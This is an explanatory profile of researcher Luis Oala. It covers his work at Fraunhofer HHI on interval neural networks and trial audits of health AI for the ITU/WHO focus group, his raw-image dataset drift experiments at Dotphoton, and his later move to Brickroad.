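# Luis Oala: from auditing machine learning at Fraunhofer HHI to Dotphoton and Brickroad

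## Who is Luis Oala, and where has he worked?

Luis Oala is a machine learning researcher who studies training data and how it can cause models to make errors. He was first a doctoral researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute in Berlin. He then led machine learning at Dotphoton, a Swiss company that works with raw camera images. By January 2026 he had moved to Brickroad, a company he co-founded.

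Csauthors.net, a database of computer science papers, lists at least 32 papers by Luis Oala from 2020 to 2025. These represent fewer than 32 separate projects, because the database lists preprints, journal versions and datasets separately. His study of raw camera images, for example, has three entries. Together, the affiliations on his papers and the minutes of United Nations meetings show when he changed employers to within a few months.

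### Fraunhofer HHI

Oala was at HHI by January 2020, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, held a workshop in Berlin on testing medical AI. ITU's *Summary* (2020) lists him as a contact at the institute. The workshop was part of the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H), a partnership between ITU and the World Health Organization that ran from July 2018 to September 2023, according to ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*. The group's chairman, Thomas Wiegand, also came from HHI. Oala helped lead its working group on assessment methods.

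At the institute he worked in Wojciech Samek's artificial intelligence department, and Samek became his most frequent co-author in these years. Oala writes on his web page that his research there aimed to understand and detect the "failure modes" of deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI. He wanted to turn that research into methods, standards and software for auditing AI, so that doctors and others in high-stakes work could rely on it.

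An algorithm audit is a structured check of whether a machine learning system works as claimed and where it fails. It is either done by someone other than the developer or follows a fixed procedure. In the focus group's trial audits, for example, teams followed a set order of steps to test health AI tools against technical, clinical, regulatory and ethical requirements.

An auditor would like a model's output to come with an uncertainty estimate, a number that shows how far the output may be wrong. A network that reconstructs a CT scan might attach one to every pixel, so that a radiologist knows which parts of the image to distrust.

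Samek and Oala worked on this case with four mathematicians, including Cosmas Heiss and Gitta Kutyniok of the Technical University of Berlin. In *Interval Neural Networks*, Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020) build a second network on top of one that is already trained. Every weight in the second network (weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does) is a range that contains the original weight. When the network processes a scan, it carries these ranges through layer by layer and produces a lower bound, the original prediction and an upper bound for each pixel. The gap between the bounds is the uncertainty estimate.

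Training penalizes the bounds when the true value falls outside them. It also penalizes their width, because otherwise they would widen until they covered every possible value and were useless to the radiologist. The prediction need not sit in the middle of its range, so the bounds can also hint at whether the true value is higher or lower than the prediction, which a symmetric error bar cannot do.

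At HHI, he also worked on semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method can go wrong when the unlabelled examples come from a different mix of cases than the labelled ones. The csauthors.net bibliography lists papers by him on this mismatch from 2020 to 2023, and a 2021 paper on using semi-supervised learning to improve uncertainty estimates for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays. He evidently still thinks well of the work, since its code is one of three projects pinned on his GitHub profile, luisoala, alongside the code for his camera research and for Croissant, a format for describing datasets.

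### From Berlin to Dotphoton

Oala's camera research began while he was still at HHI. In August 2021 he announced a project called Lens to Logit, which studied how changes in camera hardware affect a model. Such changes are one form of dataset drift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which can lower its accuracy. A hospital that buys a new microscope may find that a model trained on pictures from the old one makes more mistakes, even though the cells on the slides are the same.

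To study the problem, he used raw sensor data, the values a camera sensor records before software turns them into a viewable image. To produce an ordinary JPEG, software fills in missing colours, adjusts the white balance, removes noise and sharpens the edges. Each manufacturer does this differently. The differences usually don't matter to a person looking at the picture, but a trained model may depend on them.

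Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Images*, put this in mathematical form. Write $x_{RAW}$ for the raw sensor data and $\Phi_{Proc}$ for the data model, their term for an explicit description of the processing steps. The image that the machine learning model sees is then

$$v = \Phi_{Proc}(x_{RAW}).$$

Suppose a second camera applies a different data model, $\tilde{\Phi}_{Proc}$, and produces images $\tilde{v}$. There is dataset drift if the joint probability distribution of images and their correct labels differs between the two cameras. This definition is narrower than common usage because it includes only drift that comes from processing, and leaves out drift that comes from the world itself, such as a change in which patients visit a clinic. The researchers can control this kind of drift by rewriting the processing steps,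 and then observe what happens to the model.

Oala wrote the paper with three people from Dotphoton, the company he joined next. He shared first authorship with one of them, Marco Aversa, who was also at the University of Glasgow. The other two were Christoph Clausen and Bruno Sanguinetti, Dotphoton's chief executive. Samek, Kurt Willis and Gabriel Nobis were at HHI, as Oala was.

Oala changed jobs in the winter of 2022 to 2023. ITU's *Report of the 16th meeting (Meeting P) of the Focus Group* (2022) lists him at HHI in September 2022, and the raw-image paper still lists him there in November. ITU's report of a later meeting, scheduled for 21 to 24 March 2023 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, notes that he had "changed affiliation to Dot Photon". The paper is weaker evidence because researchers often print the institution where they did the work, even after leaving it. Without the paper, the ITU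 reports narrow the change only to a six-month period.

He kept his ties with HHI in Berlin while working at Dotphoton. The heading of his web page lists him as both Dotphoton's Head of Machine Learning and a PhD student at HHI.

### What Dotphoton does, and what he did there

Dotphoton has its office in Zug. Its best-known technology is Jetraw, an image compression algorithm, and Sanguinetti is one of its inventors. He came to the company from the University of Geneva, where he worked on quantum cryptography and light sensors. A speaker biography from an industry conference, AutoSens' *Bruno Sanguinetti*, describes the company's mission more broadly, as making large AI vision systems "scalable, affordable, and reliable" through better image processing and data management. This is promotional language without supporting figures. Compression has a clear commercial use, though, because raw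 images are large and customers who want to keep them for training need to store them.

Oala's title was Head of Machine Learning. On his web page, he described the job as building towards "metrological.ml", after metrology, the science of measurement. The phrase fits the raw-image paper, in which the camera is treated as a measuring instrument whose errors can be calibrated.

His published work from this period extends well beyond cameras. Much of it is in data-centric machine learning, which improves machine learning by studying and improving the data, with the model held fixed or treated as secondary. For example, a researcher might correct the wrong labels in a set of training pictures and then train the same model again. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *DMLR*. Oala was the first author, with Dotphoton as his affiliation, and his co-authors came from NASA, Google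 and several dozen other institutions.

He was still at the company in December 2024, when he gave a seminar called *A Fever Dream of Machine Learning Framework Composability* for Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi. He appears to have been there in September 2025 too, based on a paper he wrote with Aversa and two Glasgow researchers, Valeria Pais and Daniele Faccio.

That paper is a good example of data-centric research, partly because the result was disappointing. In *Autoguided Online Data Curation for Diffusion Model Training*, Pais, Oala and colleagues (2025) tested whether a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, learns faster if it trains only on well-chosen examples. Their selection method scores every picture in a large batch with two models, the one in training and a smaller reference model, and favours pictures that the reference model handles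 easily and the main model does not. They combined this with autoguidance, which uses a weaker model to correct the stronger one during generation.

They tried the combination on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes, and kept about a fifth of each batch. All the versions below used autoguidance and had the same total time, including any time spent on scoring. The first measure, FID, is a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. The second is how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

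| How the training pictures were chosen | FID | Class recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30.6 | 59.8 |
| Scored selection, early in training only | 31.0 | 58.8 |
| Scored selection throughout | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Random selection | 27.5 | 45.4 |

Scoring throughout training was clearly not worth the computation. Scoring only at the start did no harm, but it had no visible benefit under this budget. Random selection, which takes almost no computation, had the best FID, but the classifier recognised its pictures much less often than those of the unselected baseline. Which measure matters more depends on what the pictures are for. When the researchers instead held the number of training examples constant, early scoring improved FID from 40.4 to 34.7, though random selection again did better at 29.2.

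They advise relying on autoguidance and adding early selection only where a modest gain justifies the added complexity. The image results come from single training runs at low resolution, so the small gaps in the table may be due to chance, though the large ones probably are not.

### Brickroad, and an open doctorate

Four months later, *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) listed his new affiliation, Brickroad. He shares first authorship with Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech. They and five co-authors argue that the people whose work becomes training data receive almost none of the money it earns.

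His biography on the page for *On Roman Roads*, a talk he gave at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), lists him as Co-Founder and Chief AI Officer. The page has no date, and neither it nor the paper gives the year he and his partners founded the company. His printed affiliation changed between September 2025 and January 2026, but that may not be when he started the company, since people often start one while still working for another.

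It is less clear what Brickroad sells than what Dotphoton sells. The talk was about making it easier for data to reach AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and about who gains from the resulting value. The paper with Jia sketches a marketplace where buyers could find data, trace its origin and pay for it. Both suggest that Brickroad's business is data exchange, but that is a guess from the founder's research interests, since neither source describes a product or a customer.

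Oala's interests have changed less than his employers have. His MIT biography and the one Microsoft used in December 2024 open with the same sentence, according to which he works on "composable systems for measuring, optimizing and exchanging data states". Composable here means that the parts fit together, so that one group's dataset works with another group's software. He has worked on measuring and optimizing data since his time in Berlin, while exchanging data is the part now associated with Brickroad.

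The two biographies differ on his studies. Microsoft's omits the doctorate, while MIT CSAIL's describes him as a "final-year PhD research scientist" in Samek's department at HHI, which would mean he was still enrolled more than five years after he first appeared there. The csauthors.net bibliography lists no thesis up to 2025, and no source shows whether he has since completed the degree. Neither biography lists where he studied before HHI.

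## What did he do to make medical AI auditable?

At HHI, Oala and his colleagues built methods that show where a model is likely to be wrong. In FG-AI4H, he helped write an audit procedure for health AI and try it on three existing systems. The audits exposed weaknesses, and two of the systems could not do the job their developers had described. The audits did not test whether any of the systems helped patients.

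### How an interval neural network works

An interval neural network gives each weight a range. With a single weight of 1, a network predicts 2 for an input of 2. If the weight can range from 0.8 to 1.2, the output for that input can range from 1.6 to 2.4. The width of the output range, 0.8, is the uncertainty estimate. A true value of 2.6 would fall outside the range by 0.2.

In a deeper network, each layer's output range becomes the next layer's input range. Suppose a range of 1.6 to 2.4 enters a layer whose weight lies between −1.2 and −0.8. Because the weight is negative, the largest input gives the lowest output, −1.2 × 2.4 = −2.88, and the smallest input gives the highest, −0.8 × 1.6 = −1.28. Passing ranges through the whole network takes about twice as much computation as a pass through the original network.

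During training, the original weights stay fixed and only the ends of the ranges move. Write $z_i$ for an input, $x_i$ for the true image, and $\underline{\Phi}$ and $\overline{\Phi}$ for the lower and upper bounds that the network produces. Oala and colleagues minimize the loss

$$\sum_i \left\|\max\{x_i-\overline{\Phi}(z_i),0\}\right\|_2^2+\left\|\max\{\underline{\Phi}(z_i)-x_i,0\}\right\|_2^2+\beta\left\|\overline{\Phi}(z_i)-\underline{\Phi}(z_i)\right\|_1.$$

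The first two terms penalize true values above and below the range. The third penalizes the range's width, weighted by $\beta$. In the example, the miss adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss and the width adds 0.8$\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.12. Raising the top of the weight's range to 1.3 would extend the output range to 2.6 and lower the loss to 0.10, so training would widen the range. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same change would raise the loss from 0.44 to 0.50, so the miss would remain. The researchers suggest setting $\beta$ close to the original network's average error.

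The loss also leads to a guarantee. At its minimum, raising the upper bound slightly would add as much width penalty as it saved in misses, and this balance fixes the average overshoot at $\beta/2$. The same holds for the lower bound. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. For any pixel $j$ and any $\lambda>0$, it gives

$$P\left[\underline{\Phi}(z)_j-\lambda\beta<x_j<\overline{\Phi}(z)_j+\lambda\beta\right]\geq 1-\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

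With $\lambda=10$, for instance, at least 90% of true values should lie within the range once it is widened by 10$\beta$ at each end. The proof assumes that training has reached the minimum and that new scans resemble the training scans. An auditor could not take the second assumption for granted, because warnings matter most for unusual scans.

### How well it found errors

In *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* (2021), Oala, Heiß and colleagues tested the method on CT scans missing a 30-degree wedge of viewing angles. A conventional algorithm first made a flawed image, and a neural network then tried to repair it. The researchers used data from eight patients for training, one for tuning and one, with 330 images, for testing.

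They compared the interval network with two established methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times (128 here) with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. ProbOut trains a network to output a variance alongside each prediction, so an auditor cannot add it to a finished model without retraining. The interval method leaves the model unchanged, although the auditor still needs its weights and some suitable scans.

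The first test checked whether uncertainty estimates were high where the network made ordinary errors. In the second, the researchers altered the input almost invisibly to make the network produce a false patch in the image. In the third, they inserted the silhouette of a dove, which no training scan contained. In the last two tests, a correlation of 1 would mean that the uncertainty estimates changed exactly where the damage was.

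| Test | Interval network | Monte Carlo dropout | ProbOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors (weighted correlation) | 2211 ± 403 | 2170 ± 513 | 190 ± 28 |
| Hidden tampering (correlation) | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.12 |
| Inserted dove (correlation) | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |

The figures in the first row are large because the researchers divided each correlation by the network's mean squared error, to avoid rewarding bad networks that are uncertain everywhere. The interval network and Monte Carlo dropout are effectively tied in that row, since the gap between them is much smaller than the variation between runs. ProbOut's mean squared error was about nine times theirs, which explains much of its low score.

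The interval network most clearly outperformed the other methods on the dove test. But to score the tampering and dove tests, the researchers compared uncertainty estimates with and without the damage, and a hospital has no undamaged copy of a scan to compare. All the test images came from one patient, and the results are averages of only three training runs (the same figures appear in the 2020 preprint as averages of four).

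In the 2020 preprint, Oala and colleagues report that 76% of the true pixel values in the CT test fell inside the ranges, so a radiologist should not assume that the true value always lies between the two bounds. This does not contradict the guarantee, which applies to widened ranges. The ranges also partly indicated the direction of the error. When the prediction was off-centre, the true value was on the wider side 57% to 72% of the time, and this share rose as the range became more lopsided.

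*Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method also worked on ordinary photographs, in tests with a network that removes noise. ProbOut was slightly better at locating tampering, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.77. The interval network was better at detecting an unfamiliar kind of noise, with 0.69 against 0.44 for both of the other methods.

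### When extra data makes a model worse

Oala also studied training data, mainly with Saul Calderon-Ramirez of De Montfort University. Medical labels are expensive, so developers are tempted to add unlabelled images through semi-supervised learning. For example, a developer might have a few X-rays labelled as pneumonia or healthy, plus a large unlabelled collection that includes X-rays of patients with other lung diseases.

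*MixMOOD* (Calderon-Ramirez, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2020) tested 90 such mismatches on standard collections of everyday images. It used MixMatch, an algorithm that guesses labels for the unlabelled pictures and trains on blends of labelled and unlabelled ones. In one task, a model trained on only 150 labelled examples sorted small pictures of clothing into five classes with 72% accuracy. Adding unlabelled pictures from the same five classes raised this to 76%.

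The results were surprising when all the unlabelled pictures came from another collection. Photos of fashion products, which a person would probably have chosen as the closest match, cut accuracy to 54%, while pictures from Tiny ImageNet, mostly of unrelated objects, raised it to 79%. Results varied by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points between runs, so the gain from Tiny ImageNet may be chance, but the loss from the fashion photos is too large to dismiss as chance.

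Mismatched data usually did less harm than this. When half of the unlabelled pictures came from the right classes, the model generally did better than with no unlabelled data.

In *More Than Meets The Eye*, Calderon-Ramirez and Oala (2021) proposed choosing unlabelled data by its measured similarity to the labelled data instead of by its meaning. They used a general-purpose image network to convert both datasets into numerical features, then compared how those features were distributed. In seven of nine settings, the mismatched data that gave the best accuracy was among the two options this measure ranked closest to the labelled data. Developers can calculate the measure before training, and the researchers suggest that auditors could use it too.

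None of these experiments used medical images. The nearest equivalent to the X-ray example was unlabelled data from other classes in the same collection, which usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Writing the procedure

Methods like these help an auditor only if people roughly agree on what to test and how to report the results. ITU and WHO set up FG-AI4H to develop a standard framework for evaluating AI used in diagnosis, triage and treatment. Anyone could take part for free. Oala worked mainly in its working group on data and AI solution assessment methods (WG-DAISAM).

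Oala was one of the working group's two leaders, but sources differ on his title. On his web page, he writes that he co-chairs the group, which had more than 30 contributors. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, published in 2025, lists Pat Baird of the electronics company Philips as chair and Oala as vice-chair. The titles may have changed after Oala wrote his page, where the latest news is from August 2021, or he may have used "co-chair" loosely.

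The group first collected quality criteria from regulatory documents and drafted a questionnaire for developers, according to ITU's *Quality Criteria*. It then compiled methods for testing data and models in a draft called DEL7.3. Oala was the contact for this draft, ITU's *Data and artificial intelligence assessment methods (DAISAM) reference* (2020). The methods covered bias, robustness and interpretability (whether people can tell what a model bases its answers on).

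He also helped write ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), which gives recommendations for manufacturers and regulators. Its checklist covers a product from planning to monitoring after release, and marks the items to do first when time is short. With Pradeep Balachandran, a digital health consultant in India, he edited ITU's *Training and test data specification* (2023), which addresses errors that arise while developers prepare data. ITU labels the specification "informative", so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

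### The trial audits

In *ML4H Auditing* (2020), Oala, Fehr and colleagues tried the procedure on three machine learning for health (ML4H) systems. They put out a call for participants and chose developers who could share a model and test data, which excluded companies unwilling to share them.

Each audit had four steps. The developers first handed over the model and data. The auditors, whom the paper calls test engineers, then studied the system using a questionnaire about its purpose, data and known limits. The questionnaire took developers between half an hour and two hours. Next the auditors tested the system, and finally they wrote a report card.

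A company based in the United States and India had built a model to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The developers wanted to know whether AI could catch it early, in primary care, but their model only sorted images into normal and diseased, so it could not tell early disease from late.

About 63% of the test set had a recorded diabetes duration of zero years, and the auditors could not establish whether these people had diabetes. The records also did not show which cameras had taken the pictures. The auditors advised the company to record this, because a model's predictions can depend on traces of a particular camera instead of signs of disease. They also produced heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the result, but these were too noisy to suggest that the model used relevant features such as arteries.

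**Alzheimer's disease.** Neuroscientists in Switzerland had trained a model that used age, gender and the volumes of brain regions measured in MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people with normal cognition. They had left out 1,472 of the 2,254 records in two research datasets because those people had mild cognitive impairment or another status, but the questionnaire did not mention the exclusion. A clinic cannot leave such patients out, and the auditors concluded that the model did not fit its intended clinical use. The developers were already trying to add people with mild impairment, but this made the model perform significantly worse.

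They had also kept no separate data for testing. The auditors therefore retrained the model on 586 of the remaining records and tested it on the other 196, so their results describe the retrained version rather than the original model.

To look for bias, they compared error rates between groups and flagged any rate below 0.8 or above 1.25 times that of the largest group. The model missed 24% of Alzheimer's cases in men and 18% in women, a ratio of 1.36 before rounding, which counted as unfair. But the test included only about 100 people of each sex, and the confidence intervals were 16% to 33% for men and 10% to 26% for women. These overlap so much that the flag is a reason to collect more data, not proof that the model treats men worse. The model also missed half of the cases among people in their fifties, but that group had only seven people, so the evidence was even weaker.

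A German team had trained a model to sort images of white blood cells into 15 types to help diagnose leukemia. The auditors could not check it for bias because the images came with no information about the patients. The model's heatmaps were more reassuring than the retinopathy model's because they centred on the nucleus and the surrounding cell and ignored the background. The auditors then distorted 73 images in 16 ways. Most distortions made little difference, though some made the model more confident in wrong answers. All the data came from one laboratory in Munich, and nobody had yet tested the model on images from elsewhere.

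The auditors' most serious findings were that two models did not match their stated purpose. They found this without any advanced technique, by comparing what the developers said each model was for with what it had learned to do. An audit that measured only accuracy would have missed both problems.

The technical tests had clearer limits. Some of the standard distortions, such as artificial frost, make no sense for medical images, and nobody had a standard way to simulate realistic problems such as an ageing blood sample. The auditors did not test how well the models would work in new settings. They could not assess data quality because the developers did not supply the raw images needed. The audits also did not include clinical studies, which are needed to determine whether a tool improves care.

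The audits were not fully independent, because Christian Matek, one of the leukemia model's developers, is a co-author of the audit paper. His expertise helped interpret the results, but a regulator would want someone else to make the final judgement.

### From trial audits to standards

A year later, *Machine Learning for Health* (Oala, Murchison and colleagues, 2021), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, described what a complete auditing system might look like. An independent body, perhaps appointed by a government, would audit each tool. Its team would need technical, clinical and regulatory expertise. Developers could use the same methods for internal checks.

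The editorial also presented a demonstration platform that combined automatic performance measurements with the questionnaire and produced a report card. As in the first audits, datasets still often lack details, such as the type of scanner, that auditors need to find out why a model fails.

Oala tried to draw more researchers into this work. He guest-edited a special issue of the journal on audit methods and reports, and helped organize the ML4H 2021 conference and the open research network aiaudit.org. A second round of trial audits began in August 2021, and ITU's plan for it lists Oala among the coordinators. By September 2023, ITU had reassigned the number DEL7.3 to the playbook for this round in its list of deliverables (2023).

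The Costa Rica Institute of Technology's research portal lists 34 citations for *ML4H Auditing* and 44 for the editorial, using undated counts from the Scopus database. These citations show that researchers know the papers, but not that hospitals or regulators use the procedure.

When FG-AI4H closed in September 2023, it passed 36 completed deliverables to an ITU study group that develops technical standards. The handover did not itself make them standards, and ITU describes the work as "far from complete". WHO also published several of the deliverables, and a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, took over the community. The focus group did not address large language models, because they became a popular topic only when it was close to finishing.

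## Why did he turn to raw camera data, and what did the experiments show?

Oala had learned from the trial audits that standard image distortions can be unrealistic. Raw sensor data allows a more realistic test, because a researcher can process one recording as different cameras would.

In the experiments, changes in processing usually lowered a model's accuracy by only a few points, far less than standard distortions did. When the researchers tuned the processing to suit the model, it learned more quickly to recognise blood cells but got little better at finding cars in drone photographs. They simulated every change of camera in software, so it is still unclear how well the method predicts a model's performance with a second real camera.

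### From sensor to picture

A grid of tiny red, green and blue filters covers a typical camera sensor, so each pixel records only one colour. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) describes seven steps that turn this grid into a picture:

1. Black level correction subtracts the constant signal that the sensor adds even in the dark.
2. Demosaicing fills in each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours.
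3. White balance scales the three colours to remove the tint of the lighting.
4. Colour correction mixes the colours to adjust hue and saturation.
5. Sharpening exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels.
6. Denoising smooths out noise, some of which comes from the sharpening.
7. Gamma correction raises each value to the power 1/γ, which adjusts the overall brightness.

Small choices in these steps can change a picture noticeably. One common sharpening filter multiplies a pixel's value by five and subtracts the values of its four nearest neighbours. If the pixel is 0.6 and each neighbour is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the result is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, so a slightly brighter pixel becomes pure white. In the last step, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.48 if γ is 2.2 but 0.41 if it is 1.8.

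These steps discard information, so software cannot fully reverse them. The researchers therefore could not recover exact raw data from existing image collections and had to record their own.

The logit in the project's name, Lens to Logit, is the score a classifier gives each class before converting the scores into probabilities. The code page, *Dataset Drift Controls Using Raw Image Data and Differentiable ISPs*, is subtitled "From Raw to Logit", which is more accurate because the seven steps start at the sensor rather than the lens.

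### Blood cells and cars

The first dataset, Raw-Microscopy, contains 940 images of white blood cells from a university laboratory in western Switzerland. A model has to sort them into nine classes, including one for cells the annotator could not identify. Some classes are very small, with only eight images showing band neutrophils, an immature type of white blood cell. All the slides came from one supplier and contained cells from healthy people, and a single specialist labelled the images.

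Even these raw images are partly simulated. The microscope photographed each cell through blue, green and red filters in turn, and the team then kept one colour per pixel to imitate an ordinary sensor.

Bruno Sanguinetti and Marco Aversa created the second dataset, Raw-Drone, for Dotphoton. It has 548 small images, and a model must mark which pixels belong to cars. The researchers cut all the images from 12 photographs taken from a height of 250 metres, then split them at random into training and test sets. Pieces of the same photograph could end up in both sets, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on a new site.

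### Simulating another camera

The researchers call their first use of this data "drift synthesis". They combined three demosaicing algorithms, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods into 12 data models. They trained a network on images from each one and tested it on images from all 12, using five splits of the data.

For comparison, they also tested the networks on Common Corruptions, a standard set of distortions such as noise and blur, at medium severity. The score for cars is the area where the predicted and true car regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover.

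| Test images | Blood cells (accuracy) | Cars (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing as in training | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Different processing | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Common Corruptions | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The researchers report that the corruptions lowered performance more than thirteen times as much as the processing changes did for cells, and more than four times as much for cars. The rounded scores give ratios of about 13.5 and 3.7, while the code page, *raw2logit* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2023), has "ten to four times". The ratios are sensitive to small changes in the scores because their divisors are very small. If the processing changes had lowered the score for cells by 0.025 instead of 0.02, the ratio would drop from thirteen to eleven. The ratios also depend on how severe the corruptions are, so the scores themselves are more informative.

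The averages also hide a serious drop in performance on blood cells, caused by one combination of demosaicing, sharpening and denoising. The other combinations did little harm, but the average would mislead a hospital whose microscope used the harmful one.

The argument for drift synthesis is that adding noise to a finished picture may create an image that no camera could produce, so a failure on it is weak evidence about real use. The researchers accept that the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. They left out fog, snow and frost but kept elastic distortion, which warps the picture in a way that none of the seven steps does.

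They also argue that unrealistic tests can lead developers to choose the wrong model. For blood cells, none of the three best networks under the realistic processing changes was among the three best under the corruptions. But the networks' scores were so close that the choice of test did not matter much here. In both tasks, a developer who picked the best network under the corruptions would have lost only about two points under the realistic changes.

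### Tracing errors back to camera settings

For their other two uses, the researchers built a version of the processing in which every step is differentiable, so they can calculate how a tiny change in any setting affects the model's error.

Write $\theta_i$ for the settings of step $i$, $v_i$ for the image after that step and $v_7$ for the finished picture. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures the model's error, the chain rule gives

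$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_7}\,\frac{\partial v_7}{\partial v_6}\cdots\frac{\partial v_{i+1}}{\partial v_i}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Suppose one pixel has a raw value of 0.25 and the software processes it in only two steps, multiplying it by a gain of 1 and then taking the square root, which gives 0.5. Suppose also that the loss falls by 2 for each unit of added brightness. At this point the square root has a slope of 1, and the gain step has a slope of 0.25, the raw value. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gain is −2 × 1 × 0.25 = −0.5, so raising the gain to 1.1 should lower the loss by about 0.05.

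Ordinary training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the calculation continues past the network into the camera's processing. The paper's equations have 78 adjustable values for that processing, while the blood cell network has about 11.2 million.

**Drift forensics** uses these derivatives to look for settings that damage the model. If $V$ stands for the normal images, $\tilde{V}$ for the same images under altered settings and $Y$ for the correct labels, the search minimizes

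$$\lambda\,\|V-\tilde{V}\|_2^2-\mathcal{L}(\tilde{V},Y).$$

The first term penalizes visible changes to the images, and the second rewards errors by the model. A smaller $\lambda$ allows larger changes.

For blood cells, the most harmful individual changes were to the black level and the denoising. The size of the visible change did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. In one comparison, changing the blur altered the images almost twice as much as changing the black level, but accuracy fell by about a third less. Changing the sharpening altered the images without reducing accuracy. The car model was less sensitive overall.

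A company could use such results to tell a hospital which microscope settings not to change. However, the formula does not require the altered settings to match those of a real camera, so the results show weaknesses but not how often a hospital would encounter them.

**Drift optimization** reverses the search and adjusts the processing to help the model. The researchers trained networks with fixed processing and with processing that changed during training, on both dim and bright images. The table gives average scores over the course of training.

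| Task and images | Fixed processing | Tuned processing |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, dim | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Blood cells, bright | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| Cars, dim | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Cars, bright | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |

On blood cells, tuning raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points during the first half of training. It probably helped mostly by making learning faster and steadier, not by making the finished model 25 points better, since networks with fixed processing averaged 0.82 after full training in the drift synthesis experiment. That would still be useful to a laboratory with little computing power. For cars, the researchers saw no stabilizing effect.

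The tuned pictures sometimes contained visible artifacts and looked worse to people. The researchers expect a trade-off between making images for people and making them for models, although a laboratory that keeps the raw data could process it once for the doctor and once for the model.

They also tried training almost directly on raw data, skipping most of the processing. This gave an average of 0.75 on blood cells, similar to tuned processing, but only 0.60 on cars.

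### The missing test

The experiments used two small datasets, with one type of network for each. They did not test changes in the lens, stain or lamp, which alter an image before the software processes it.

The most useful next experiment would be to photograph the same slides with two real microscopes. Researchers could process the first microscope's raw data in the style of the second, then check whether the model makes the same mistakes on the simulated images as on the real ones. This would require knowing the second manufacturer's processing steps, whereas Oala and his colleagues used algorithms from public software packages. No independent group appears to have run such a test by late 2026.

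Other researchers have developed the broader idea that models need different image processing from people. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that conventional processing serves human viewers and can discard physical details, and it adapts networks trained on ordinary pictures to raw data. In *Beyond RGB*, Gamrian (2025) lets a model learn how to combine several processing functions to detect objects. In *Dr. RAW*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) run several vision tasks on raw data, but they first correct for differences between sensors and lighting, since raw data also varies from camera to camera. These studies make Oala's premise more plausible, but they don't test his three drift methods.

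### The link to Dotphoton's product

The final version of the camera paper came out in 2023, after Oala had moved from HHI to Dotphoton, and lists both affiliations.

The team used Jetraw, Dotphoton's compression software, to extract the raw microscope images and to simulate the dim ones. According to a company profile from the conference Applied Machine Learning Days, Jetraw uses a physical model of the camera to shrink raw files to between a fifth and a tenth of their size. A project page from the European Space Agency (ESA) gives the same range and includes an argument similar to Oala's, that compression designed for the human eye can leave invisible flaws that limit algorithms.

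Dotphoton's manual, *Jetraw Image Compression*, describes a step that replaces the image's noise using the camera's known statistics. The restored file is therefore probably not identical to the original, although the profile calls the compression "lossless" and the differences may have no practical effect. According to the manual, choosing the wrong camera profile may reduce image quality.

Dotphoton had a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that more researchers should have access to raw data, since it sells software for storing such data. The team released its datasets and experiment code, so others can check the results.

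### From recorded images to generated ones

At Dotphoton, Oala also worked on artificial images, which could help where labels are expensive and privacy rules restrict sharing. *DiffInfinite* (Aversa, Hägele et al., 2023) presents a diffusion model that generates microscope images of tissue at any size, along with a map of the tissue types. Oala was the last author, and his co-authors included Samek and Gabriel Nobis of HHI.

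Pathologists look at both individual cells and the wider arrangement of tissue. A model that generates small tiles can get the cells right, but joining the tiles may leave visible seams. DiffInfinite first generates a rough map of the tissue for a chosen cancer subtype. It then removes noise from the whole image in overlapping patches, which are placed randomly at each step so that no fixed seams form.

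To test the results, the researchers showed ten pathologists 60 images, half of them real. The pathologists told real from artificial 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and reported low confidence in their answers. The artificial images were convincing but still had flaws. For example, some cell nuclei looked too uniform, and some tumours ended too abruptly.

The artificial images were most useful for outlining different types of tissue. A model trained on real images scored 0.61 on a measure that penalizes both missed areas and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Adding artificial images raised the score to 0.71, but a model trained only on artificial images scored 0.47.

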